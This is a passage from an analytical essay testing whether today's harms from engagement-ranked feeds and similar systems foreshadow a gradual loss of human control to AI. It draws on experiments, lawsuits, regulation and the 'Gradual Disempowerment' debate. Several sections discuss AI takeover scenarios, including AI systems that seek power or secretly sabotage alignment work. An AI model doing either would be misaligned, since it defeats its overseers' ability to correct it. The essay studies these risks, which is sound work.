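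Facebook's response was slow and partial. In 2020 it stopped boosting posts that it expected long chains of people to reshare, but only on subjects such as politics and health. According to an internal memo from that April, Zuckerberg didn't want to go further if doing so materially reduced interactions. By September 2020 Facebook had cut the weight of the angry-face reaction to zero. The Washington Post later reported that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and that their activity didn't fall.

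This closely matches the early stage of Christiano's story, in which people recognize a bad proxy and patch it. But Facebook took years to patch the angry face, and the change didn't reduce activity on the site. Competition could explain the delay only if the company wrongly expected to lose users.

### What experiments have found

There is fairly good evidence that engagement is a poor proxy for people's preferences. In a 2025 study, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users about posts from their ranked feed and posts they would have seen in chronological order. Of the political posts, 62 per cent of those in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of those in chronological order. Users did not prefer the ranked feed's political posts to the chronological ones.

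Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a similar finding about X, formerly Twitter. Ziv Epstein and colleagues asked 715 users about their values, then compared posts from accounts those users followed with posts in the feed that X ranks for them. X was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values. People often reply to things that annoy them, and the ranking treats a reply as a sign of interest. The researchers built a browser extension that re-ranks the feed by the user's stated values, but they warn that it could echo the user's tastes.

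Neither study measured whether feeds change people. The largest experiments on that question took place during the 2020 US election, when Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics. In one, published in *Science* in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed for three months and left the others with the usual ranking. The sample included 23,391 people on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram.

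People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and those on Facebook saw fewer uncivil posts. But Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on political polarization, political knowledge or the main attitudes they measured. In a companion experiment, they removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. These users saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about the news. Their political attitudes didn't measurably change either.

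If feeds were radicalizing people quickly, samples of this size should have shown it. But the results don't establish that feeds are harmless, for at least three reasons. One is that Facebook introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, in the middle of the experiment, as Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024. The ranked feed therefore carried less misinformation than usual, which would have made it look better compared with the chronological one. Their criticism mainly concerns what people saw, but a milder feed might also have had a weaker effect on attitudes.

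Three months is also short for users who had spent years with the ranked feed. And an experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people leaves everyone else with the ranked one. If the ranking had led a Polish party to make 80 per cent of its posts negative, a user switched to a chronological feed would still see that party's negative posts. Only a change for all users could show whether the party would become less negative again.

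Two later experiments did find effects. In one, published in *Science* in November 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to re-rank the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. Some saw more posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and others saw fewer. Those who saw more felt colder towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw fewer felt warmer by about the same amount. Piccardi and colleagues compare this shift to about three years of change in the United States. The finding needn't contradict the 2020 results, because a chronological feed isn't designed to remove hostile posts and may contain more politics overall.

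In the other experiment, which Germain Gauthier and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, almost 5,000 American users of X spent seven weeks in 2023 with either the ranked or the chronological feed. Those who switched to the ranked feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions on several issues. They also became about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans emphasize. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not move opinions back. One likely reason is that the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still saw after leaving it. Neither switch significantly changed how hostile people felt towards the other party.

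The study by Gauthier and colleagues is the best evidence for Russell's general worry, since a feed changed some people's political views within weeks. It doesn't confirm his mechanism, because it didn't show that the change made users more predictable or that the software gained anything from it. The effect was also only a few points on one platform, which is far smaller than the consequences Russell warns of, such as the end of NATO.

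### American juries and a settlement

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had harmed a 20-year-old woman through the design of their apps. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Her lawyers challenged the design of the apps rather than the posts she had seen. Duffy (2026), in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*, reports that the jury concluded the companies knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn people. The jury awarded her $6 million. According to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), this was the first time a jury had treated social media apps as defective products.

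Jurors saw internal Meta documents, including one that reportedly read "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens", according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026). Meta answered that nobody can link teenagers' mental health to a single app. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports, and Meta has appealed. The case was the first of more than 1,500 similar ones to reach trial. The verdict shows that an ordinary court can examine how a feed works and hold its owner responsible, though one woman's case can't establish how feeds affect the average teenager.

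New Mexico won much more, with $942 million in judgments against Meta over the safety of minors, according to CBS News' *Jury finds Facebook liable of deceiving users in Cambridge Analytica case*. The article reports that the court also ordered age checks and time limits.

On August 26 Meta settled with nearly all the other states, on terms set out in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Users under 18 are limited by default to two hours a day and blocked from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must hide the number of likes from them and pay for an independent auditor who can report concerns directly to the states. According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), a federal judge signed the agreement the same day, and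 Meta has six months to change its products and ten years to pay up to $17.2 billion.

The settlement works out to $1.72 billion a year. Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states* puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, so the company will pay at most about three days' revenue each year. Florida refused to sign because it considered the settlement too weak.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, makes a more basic criticism. He told the Associated Press that the settlement "allows Meta to define harm" (published in The Korea Times as *Time limits, midnight cutoff*, 2026). He compares the time limit to allowing children two hours of cigarettes a day. Teenagers will be able to choose a feed without personalized ranking, but they have to ask for it. For those who don't, the settlement mostly reduces the hours they can spend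 on a feed that is still optimized for the proxy.

### Action in Europe and Australia

The European Commission has come closer to targeting the proxy. It enforces the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to reduce the risks their designs create, and it can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll and other features could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called this "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July the Commission reached similar findings about Facebook and Instagram.

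On November 6 the European Commission turned to how TikTok ranks videos. Someone who lingers on videos about sadness or body image gets more of them, and the "not interested" button may not help, because the ranking gives more weight to how long she watches than to what she says she wants. According to ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*, the Commission wants TikTok to stop using watch time to rank videos and to rely more on users' explicit preferences. This would directly change the measure used for ranking, which the American settlement doesn't do.

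However, these findings are only preliminary. They don't change anyone's feed, and the companies can still contest them or offer changes. The Commission opened its case against Meta in May 2024. Eunews (2026) reports that 52 members of the European Parliament complained in September 2026 that American courts had secured protections faster. A Commission spokesman replied that the American case had taken three years and would need ten to take full effect, whereas the Commission had reached the same preliminary conclusions in two.

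Australia went furthest by requiring platforms, since December 10, 2025, to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from holding an account. The country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and again in March and April 2026. The second survey covered 803 children, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026).

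| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before the law | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

About a fifth of account holders gave up their accounts, but only about one user in twenty stopped using the platforms. Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia's Social Media Ban* reports that about half of the children who kept accounts said nobody had asked them to prove their age. Parents also became less aware of what their children were doing online, and more children used messaging apps every day. A separate study in *The BMJ* of 408 young people found insufficient evidence of any substantial early effect.

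The government responded in September by doubling the maximum penalty to A$99 million and giving the regulator more power to demand documents (Biometric Update, *Australia expands eSafety powers, doubles penalties in platform accountability push*, 2026). By December Meta had removed more than 1.5 million accounts, half of them since July, and the regulator was investigating Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube (HeadTopics, *Meta removes 1.5 million accounts*). The number of accounts removed is a rather poor proxy for the number of children who have left. Meta points out that one person can hold several accounts, and a child who opens a new account after each removal would be counted again each time the new one is removed. The surveys are a better measure, but their figures predate the higher penalties, so it is too early to say whether the law will work.

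### Scoring the case

A defender of existing institutions who sees feeds as causing ordinary damage and a critic who thinks control is already lost could agree on all these facts and still score them differently. The table shows estimates of how strongly each would say the five features point to a loss of control.

| Feature | Defender | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to notice | Weak | Moderate |
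| Irreversibility | Weak | Moderate |
| Switch-off cost | Weak | Moderate |
| Competitive lock-in | Moderate | Strong |
| Resistance by the system | None | Weak |

Many people noticed the problem. Facebook's own researchers documented it, and academics can now test X's feed with a browser extension, without the company's permission. The critic can answer that the public learned about the 2018 change mainly because one employee copied documents, and that feeds affect the public debate in which people would have to notice their effects. But that debate still produced a settlement with attorneys general from both American parties and an Australian law supported by both sides of parliament. People who had used these feeds for a decade could evidently still turn against them.

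The defender can argue that feeds are reversible, because Facebook changed the weight of the angry-face reaction without losing activity, and a company can change a ranking formula as quickly as any other software. The X experiment supports the critic, because people who had followed new accounts under the ranked feed kept seeing them after that feed was gone. A teenager also can't recover the years she spent scrolling at night. But these harms don't stop anyone from changing the feed for future users. Carl Shulman expected well-aligned AI to help people reverse click maximization. Courts and parliaments have begun to do so without it, though so far they have changed children's access and hours much more than the ranking.

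How much people would lose by switching off a social media feed depends on whether they remove only the engagement ranking or the whole platform. Facebook still worked for the thousands of people who had a chronological feed for three months, so society could evidently manage without engagement ranking, although the companies would lose viewing time and advertising. Users would lose much more if the platforms were removed, since many people's friends and customers are there. The Australian children who kept using the platforms presumably felt they would lose too much by leaving, or saw no reason to obey.

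The critic's case is strongest on competitive lock-in. Companies face a similar problem to the students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok together. Meta says that when teenagers can't use one app, "they simply move to another", and urges TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits. Meta has an obvious interest in restricting its rivals, but its claim may still be true.

The settlement addresses this problem by requiring Meta to tighten its limits only if its rivals do too. If other platforms agree to similar terms, Meta's daily limit for teenagers falls from two hours to one, and the overnight block grows to cover 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The clause gives TikTok and YouTube no reason to agree to such terms, since they would gain teenagers' time by refusing, but lawsuits and fines could. The defender can also argue that competition doesn't rule out every change that reduces viewing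 time, since Facebook accepted some loss of it in 2018.

An engineer can make a feed sort posts by date, and the ranking formula can't detect a lawsuit or resist the change. The resistance comes from companies, which appeal against verdicts and lobby legislators. Clarke notes that Facebook spent $17 million on lobbying the US government in 2019, when regulators were trying to restrict it. This is displaced control, in which a company has the power to stop the system. A critic could add that a feed's owner might use it to turn voters against regulation, and the X experiment suggests that feeds can shift some political opinions. That would be a serious abuse of power, but the owner would be responsible for it, and a court could still order him to stop.

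## Whether today's cases are evidence about the future

A court can stop a feed's owner today because judges can follow how a feed works, the owner's staff carry out court orders, and a trial that takes years still ends in time to help later users. Those who see present harms as precursors expect AI to erode all of these advantages. Their argument goes like this:

1. Present systems harm people by pursuing proxies.
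2. Later, more capable systems will harm people by the same mechanism.
3. People can correct the harm today because they understand the systems well enough, because institutions can't run without human participation, and because there is time.
4. AI will weaken human understanding and participation, and leave less time.
5. Correction will therefore eventually fail.

The cases so far mostly support the first step of this argument, and even critics can accept that later systems will also pursue some bad proxies. The dispute is about what makes correction work and whether it will keep working.

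### Gradual disempowerment

The main support for the claims about participation comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, if far from perfectly, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But they think it matters more that these systems can't function without human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

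Their example for the economy is coffee. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money mainly because she is paid for her work. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of US GDP, and pay for labour is about 60 per cent. If AI did most of the work, money would by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want.

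Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A state that taxes skilled work has a reason to educate its citizens, and even a dictator depends on guards, who could refuse an order. If AI systems produced the taxable wealth and did the guards' work, a government could ignore a general strike. Ideologies have also depended on people to spread them. Harmful ideas have always spread, but an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology even after it had ruined every human who believed it.

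Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on each system to keep the others in check can just move the problem. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, this replaces the lost wages, but people then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies that gain from replacing workers can also spend the profits on lobbying and advertising. Kulveit has since complained that when he describes how people could lose influence over one system, his listeners tend to reply that another will save them.

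This can happen even if no AI system seeks power or disobeys, and even if people don't become poor. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for the case where people keep getting richer while their share of influence over the economy shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

Bad proxies are therefore only part of the thesis. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to follow institutions' existing harmful incentives more effectively, but software that did exactly what its owner wanted could still take a clerk's job, and some of her influence with it. Robodebt and Facebook's feed harmed people without making them unnecessary, so neither is an early case of the main mechanism. The endoscopists who may have lost skill after working with AI are somewhat closer to it, although their hospitals still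 needed them.

### Whether participation protects people

Countries that live off oil offer a partial test of what happens when a state needs its citizens less, because a government that sells oil relies less on their taxes and skilled work. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on such "rentier states", which can become more independent of their citizens and use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Norway is an exception, since it was already a democracy when it found oil and it stayed one. Good institutions may be able to outlast the dependence that helped create them. But Norway still taxes its workers and needs them to run the country, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state needed neither their taxes nor their work.

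Rich countries also spend heavily on people who don't work, such as pensioners and the severely ill. In a discussion of the thesis, one commenter asked why economies support so many of them, and another answered that the people who do work care about their relatives. This answer helps Kulveit's side because, if so, the support depends on the influence that other people get from working.

Although the victims of Robodebt had little economic power, the scheme ended because lawyers, judges and eventually voters took up their cause. So the people harmed don't have to be indispensable themselves. But correction depended on people working in courts, newspapers and government offices, and a state that automated those jobs would have fewer people in a position to object. The claim that participation protects people is fairly plausible in this weaker form.

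### Whether AI will spread slowly

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to hand decisions to AI because those that insist on close human oversight will lose to those that don't. They also expect people to stop training for jobs that machines may soon take, which would speed up the change before the machines are ready.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the change will take decades. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity. Companies have to turn a new method into products, and customers then have to reorganize their work. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric generators did little for productivity. The gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines.

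Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 examples of software used to predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

Some of their examples also show people catching a bad measure. The health software company Epic had a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One sign it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. After a sudden stock market crash in 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, new rules introduced circuit breakers, which pause trading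 when prices move too sharply.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that people will become unnecessary. When machines take over a task, it becomes cheap, and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to be controlling AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the software, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a law that requires a doctor's signature on a prescription applies however capable the program is.

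Their critics dispute both the forecast and what follows from it. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces strict speed limits. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a post on an online forum, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. That seems right, because slow adoption in the early years would be unsurprising on either view.

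A slow change isn't necessarily a safe one, either. If AI took 40 years to replace most human work, people would still have to use that time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. One encouraging precedent is that tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match have been freely available for years, and defenders have made good use of them. But in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor call the American government's work on resilience "underwhelming" and blame decades of accumulated vetoes and procedure. They describe their view of AI as partly a prescription, and the American government is far from following this part of it.

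Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world in which AI is much more advanced than today but people are still in control, and they decline to predict what will happen after that. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with a world in which AI can do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply than people. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about the next few decades without refuting the thesis. They give good reasons to think there will be time, but weaker reasons to think human participation will survive.

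### The corporation objection

In 2022 Katja Grace, who studies forecasts about AI, objected that the usual argument for an AI catastrophe would also apply to corporations. A large company pursues profit, which is a proxy, and can do far more than any single person. It can also hide the damage it does and lobby against reform. If these traits were enough to cause a loss of control, people would have lost control to companies long ago, but they still tax companies, fine them and sometimes break them up.

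Kulveit and colleagues could reasonably reply that a company is made up of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or vote, and that it needs customers with money. AI could remove these limits, so centuries of experience with ordinary companies is weak evidence about companies with no human staff.

But this reply weakens the warning as well as the reassurance. If human staff make today's companies so different from automated ones that we can't take comfort from having survived them, then the harm they have done is also weaker evidence about automated companies. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence governments and public opinion. Smoking later fell in many rich countries because of taxes, lawsuits, advertising bans and changing attitudes. Anyone who cites the industry's campaign as evidence of how economic power spreads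 has to count its later defeats too.

### Whether people would get a warning

Tom Davidson thinks people can deal with a gradual loss of influence as it emerges. They could watch it happen, understand it much better than they can today, and use powerful AI to help fix it, whereas a coup might be over before anyone could respond. He concludes that most of the work on gradual loss of influence can wait.

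Waiting makes sense if people can still act once they understand the problem. But in relative disempowerment, GDP grows and living standards rise, so people who rely on the usual statistics could miss the problem until they had much less power to solve it. The change might not be slow either, as one commenter thinks that what Kulveit calls gradual could take anywhere from a few months to several years.

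Davidson also doubts that the AI in this story could stay the way it is. AI systems that wanted power for themselves would pose the danger of an ordinary takeover, and systems that reliably served people's interests would help people keep control, so disempowerment without a takeover seems to need something in between. But companies would set millions of these in-between systems to work on making AI more trustworthy. Davidson expects that either the work would succeed, with each generation improving the next, or it would fail because the systems were secretly sabotaging it. He grants that the middle state might last if people knew how to build truthful AI and chose not to.

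Kulveit answers that people could lose influence even if the AI isn't very flawed. It could do what its developer wants and settle conflicts between the developer's wishes tolerably well. Much of this disagreement is about whose wishes the AI follows, since a system can do everything a tax office wants without helping taxpayers.

Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, argues that AI aligned with its users would warn them of threats to their power. For example, a shareholder could ask her AI whether a proposed change in how the company is run would leave her powerless, and vote against it if so. She could do this just to protect her own power, without coordinating with anybody or caring about humanity.

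Kulveit asks who could do this. He expects the most capable systems to come from companies and governments and to serve those institutions. He imagines an AI adviser telling its user that she is losing her influence and that only a massive reform of government could save it. The adviser then declines to help because destabilizing the government is illegal. He says even chief executives and prime ministers often serve their institutions more than they direct them.

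Another defender of the thesis imagines two competing teams of people and AI. One tells its AI to gain as much power as possible, and the other adds the condition that people must stay in charge. In his scenario, only the more powerful team survives, and he expects that to be the first team. Greenblatt questions why only one team should survive. He also thinks the second team's AI could compete just as hard while leaving people the final say over how to use what it gained.

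Greenblatt and the defender of the thesis disagree about whether staying in charge of AI reduces a team's power once or continually, and neither has data that could settle the question. Suppose two teams start with equal power. If the careful team loses 10 per cent of its power once, while it makes sure its AI is trustworthy, it keeps about 47 per cent of the total. If it instead loses 10 per cent of its remaining power every year, it has 26 per cent of the total after ten years and about half a per cent after fifty. Greenblatt expects something like the single loss. The defender expects developers to keep giving up safety for performance, because proving that a system is safe will always take a lot of resources.

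Greenblatt's argument is strongest for people who already hold shares or offices. It gives a good reason to doubt that *all* humans would lose control, and Davidson also thinks power would more likely end up with a few people. But if a few hundred shareholders took their AI's advice and kept their power, while everyone else permanently lost the ability to change anything, the public would still have lost control.

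### Small harms that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause a catastrophe. In the decisive kind, a very capable system suddenly overwhelms humanity. In the accumulative kind, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure computer systems and loss of trust, weaken a society until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse it can't reverse.

Her account still gives a reason to count small harms. Suppose a society can survive a shock of up to size 100. Each harmful system lowers this limit by 5, and each correction raises it by 4. After 40 corrected harms, the limit is 60, so a shock of 70 that the society could once have survived would now be fatal. Someone who checked only whether each harm was corrected would count 40 successes and miss the falling limit.

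But people also learn from harms. If each correction raised the limit by 6, by leaving behind a new law or a better alarm, the same 40 harms would raise it to 140. Circuit breakers came from this kind of learning. Repair can also be incomplete, as it was for the Australians who trusted their government less after Robodebt. The same number of harms can therefore leave a society weaker or stronger, depending on what each repair leaves behind. Nobody has measured this for harms from AI, and lost trust and a new law would be difficult to put on the same scale.

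### Farming, New Zealand and the British crown

Historical precedents could show whether people ever get locked in. Clarke cites farming and the colonization of New Zealand as support for the worry, but calls them "far from decisive evidence".

Farming shares part of the proposed mechanism. According to research Clarke cites, farming societies used their greater political and military power to displace or eliminate foragers, so a community that disliked farming couldn't safely refuse it. This is competitive lock-in, followed by the dependence described earlier, and it didn't require a malicious actor. But farmers still ran their own villages, and being stuck with a way of producing food is a much smaller loss of control than being unable to govern themselves. People's work also remained just as necessary, so farming can't be a precedent for disempowerment through replacement.

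New Zealand resembles the feared outcome much more closely, since the Māori permanently lost a great deal of influence over their country. The gun trade, which no tribe could safely refuse, also let the British gain land cheaply. In 1848 they bought more than 30 per cent of New Zealand for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. More land made room for more settlers, who could come to dominate a farming economy. The British then needed Māori cooperation less, which fits Kulveit's account rather well.

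But the settlers, unlike software trained on a proxy, had their own aims from the start and the support of an empire. The case shows how a group can lose control to a stronger one with different aims, but not how a group could lose control to its own tools or institutions.

Kulveit adds another precedent. British officials still collect taxes for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king no longer sets the taxes or decides how to spend them. Owners and politicians might likewise keep formal power over AI without real control. One commenter objects that kings lost their power through conflict rather than gradual drift. Charles I was executed, Parliament's side overthrew James II, and later kings gave way peacefully with those examples in mind. The power also went to other people, who had fought for it. On this reading, the crown is a better precedent for a takeover than for gradual disempowerment.

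Another weakness of all these precedents is that Clarke and Kulveit picked them because somebody did get locked in or lose power. They show that lock-in is possible, but nobody can tell how likely it is without also counting the cases where similar pressures led to no lock-in. Clarke himself suggests looking for such cases. One might be the 1987 international agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed to replace the chemicals even though companies profited from them and many products depended on them.

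### How much a correction proves

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that correction will eventually fail (all the numbers here are invented), and then she sees people correct a harmful system. She would expect to see this 95 per cent of the time if correction is going to keep working, and 90 per cent of the time if it is going to fail later. The second figure is also high because Christiano's story begins with successful repairs too.

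To work out what she has learned, she can picture 1,000 possible worlds. Correction later fails in 200 of them, and in 180 of those a correction succeeds now. Correction keeps working in the other 800, and in 760 of those a correction succeeds now. She has seen a correction succeed, which happens in 940 of the worlds, and correction later fails in 180 of those, or 19 per cent. Her estimate of later failure should therefore fall from 20 per cent to 19, which makes her only very slightly more optimistic.

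Suppose instead that she sees the cost of switching AI systems off rise year after year. She would expect to see this 80 per cent of the time if correction is going to fail and 40 per cent of the time if it isn't. She would therefore see it in 160 of the 200 worlds where correction fails and 320 of the 800 where it doesn't. Correction fails in 160 of those 480 worlds, so her estimate rises from 20 to 33 per cent.

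| What she sees | How likely if correction later fails | How likely if it keeps working | Her new estimate of later failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another harmful proxy | 95% | 95% | 20% |
| People correct a harmful system | 90% | 95% | 19% |
| People fail to correct one | 10% | 5% | 33% |
| Switch-off cost rises | 80% | 40% | 33% |
| Switch-off cost doesn't rise | 20% | 60% | 8% |

She learns nothing from another harmful proxy, since she expected to see one whether or not humanity was losing control. A long list of scandals is therefore poor evidence that humanity is losing control, even if every scandal on it is real. Successful corrections are only slightly better evidence that it isn't. Ten of them would lower her estimate to 13 per cent if they were independent, but they wouldn't be, because the same courts and newspapers would have helped with several of them.

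Good economic news is weak evidence for the same reason. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the journalist Derek Thompson that low unemployment and rising wages, even in jobs that seemed vulnerable, are what we would expect from a normal technology. But Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages also rise at first, while AI does part of the work, then collapse before AI can do all of it.

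The result for the switch-off cost depends heavily on the 40 per cent chance that this cost rises even if correction keeps working. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say that the chance is almost as high as it would be if correction failed, because people come to rely on any useful technology, as they did on electricity. If the figure were 70 per cent, the same trend would raise her estimate only to 22 per cent. She would learn more by checking whether people can still modify the systems or replace them piece by piece. She would also have to avoid counting one trend twice. For example, if hospitals lose the staff who could work without software, the switch-off cost rises and fewer people have the skills needed for repairs, but both changes have the same cause.

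Even with these adjustments, the number of harms is less informative than trends in the features that make correction possible. Useful trends would include how long faults go unnoticed, how fully they are repaired, whether substitutes exist, and how many people can still check a system's work. These trends can also give reason to worry less, as when GPT-4o became easier to withdraw within six months.

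Few of these trends have regular statistics. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and how much money AI spends without supervision. They would also track the complexity of laws, as a rough sign of whether people can understand them. These measures are proxies too, and would stop working if they became targets. For example, a government could make its laws look easier to understand by passing very short ones that leave every difficult question to software.
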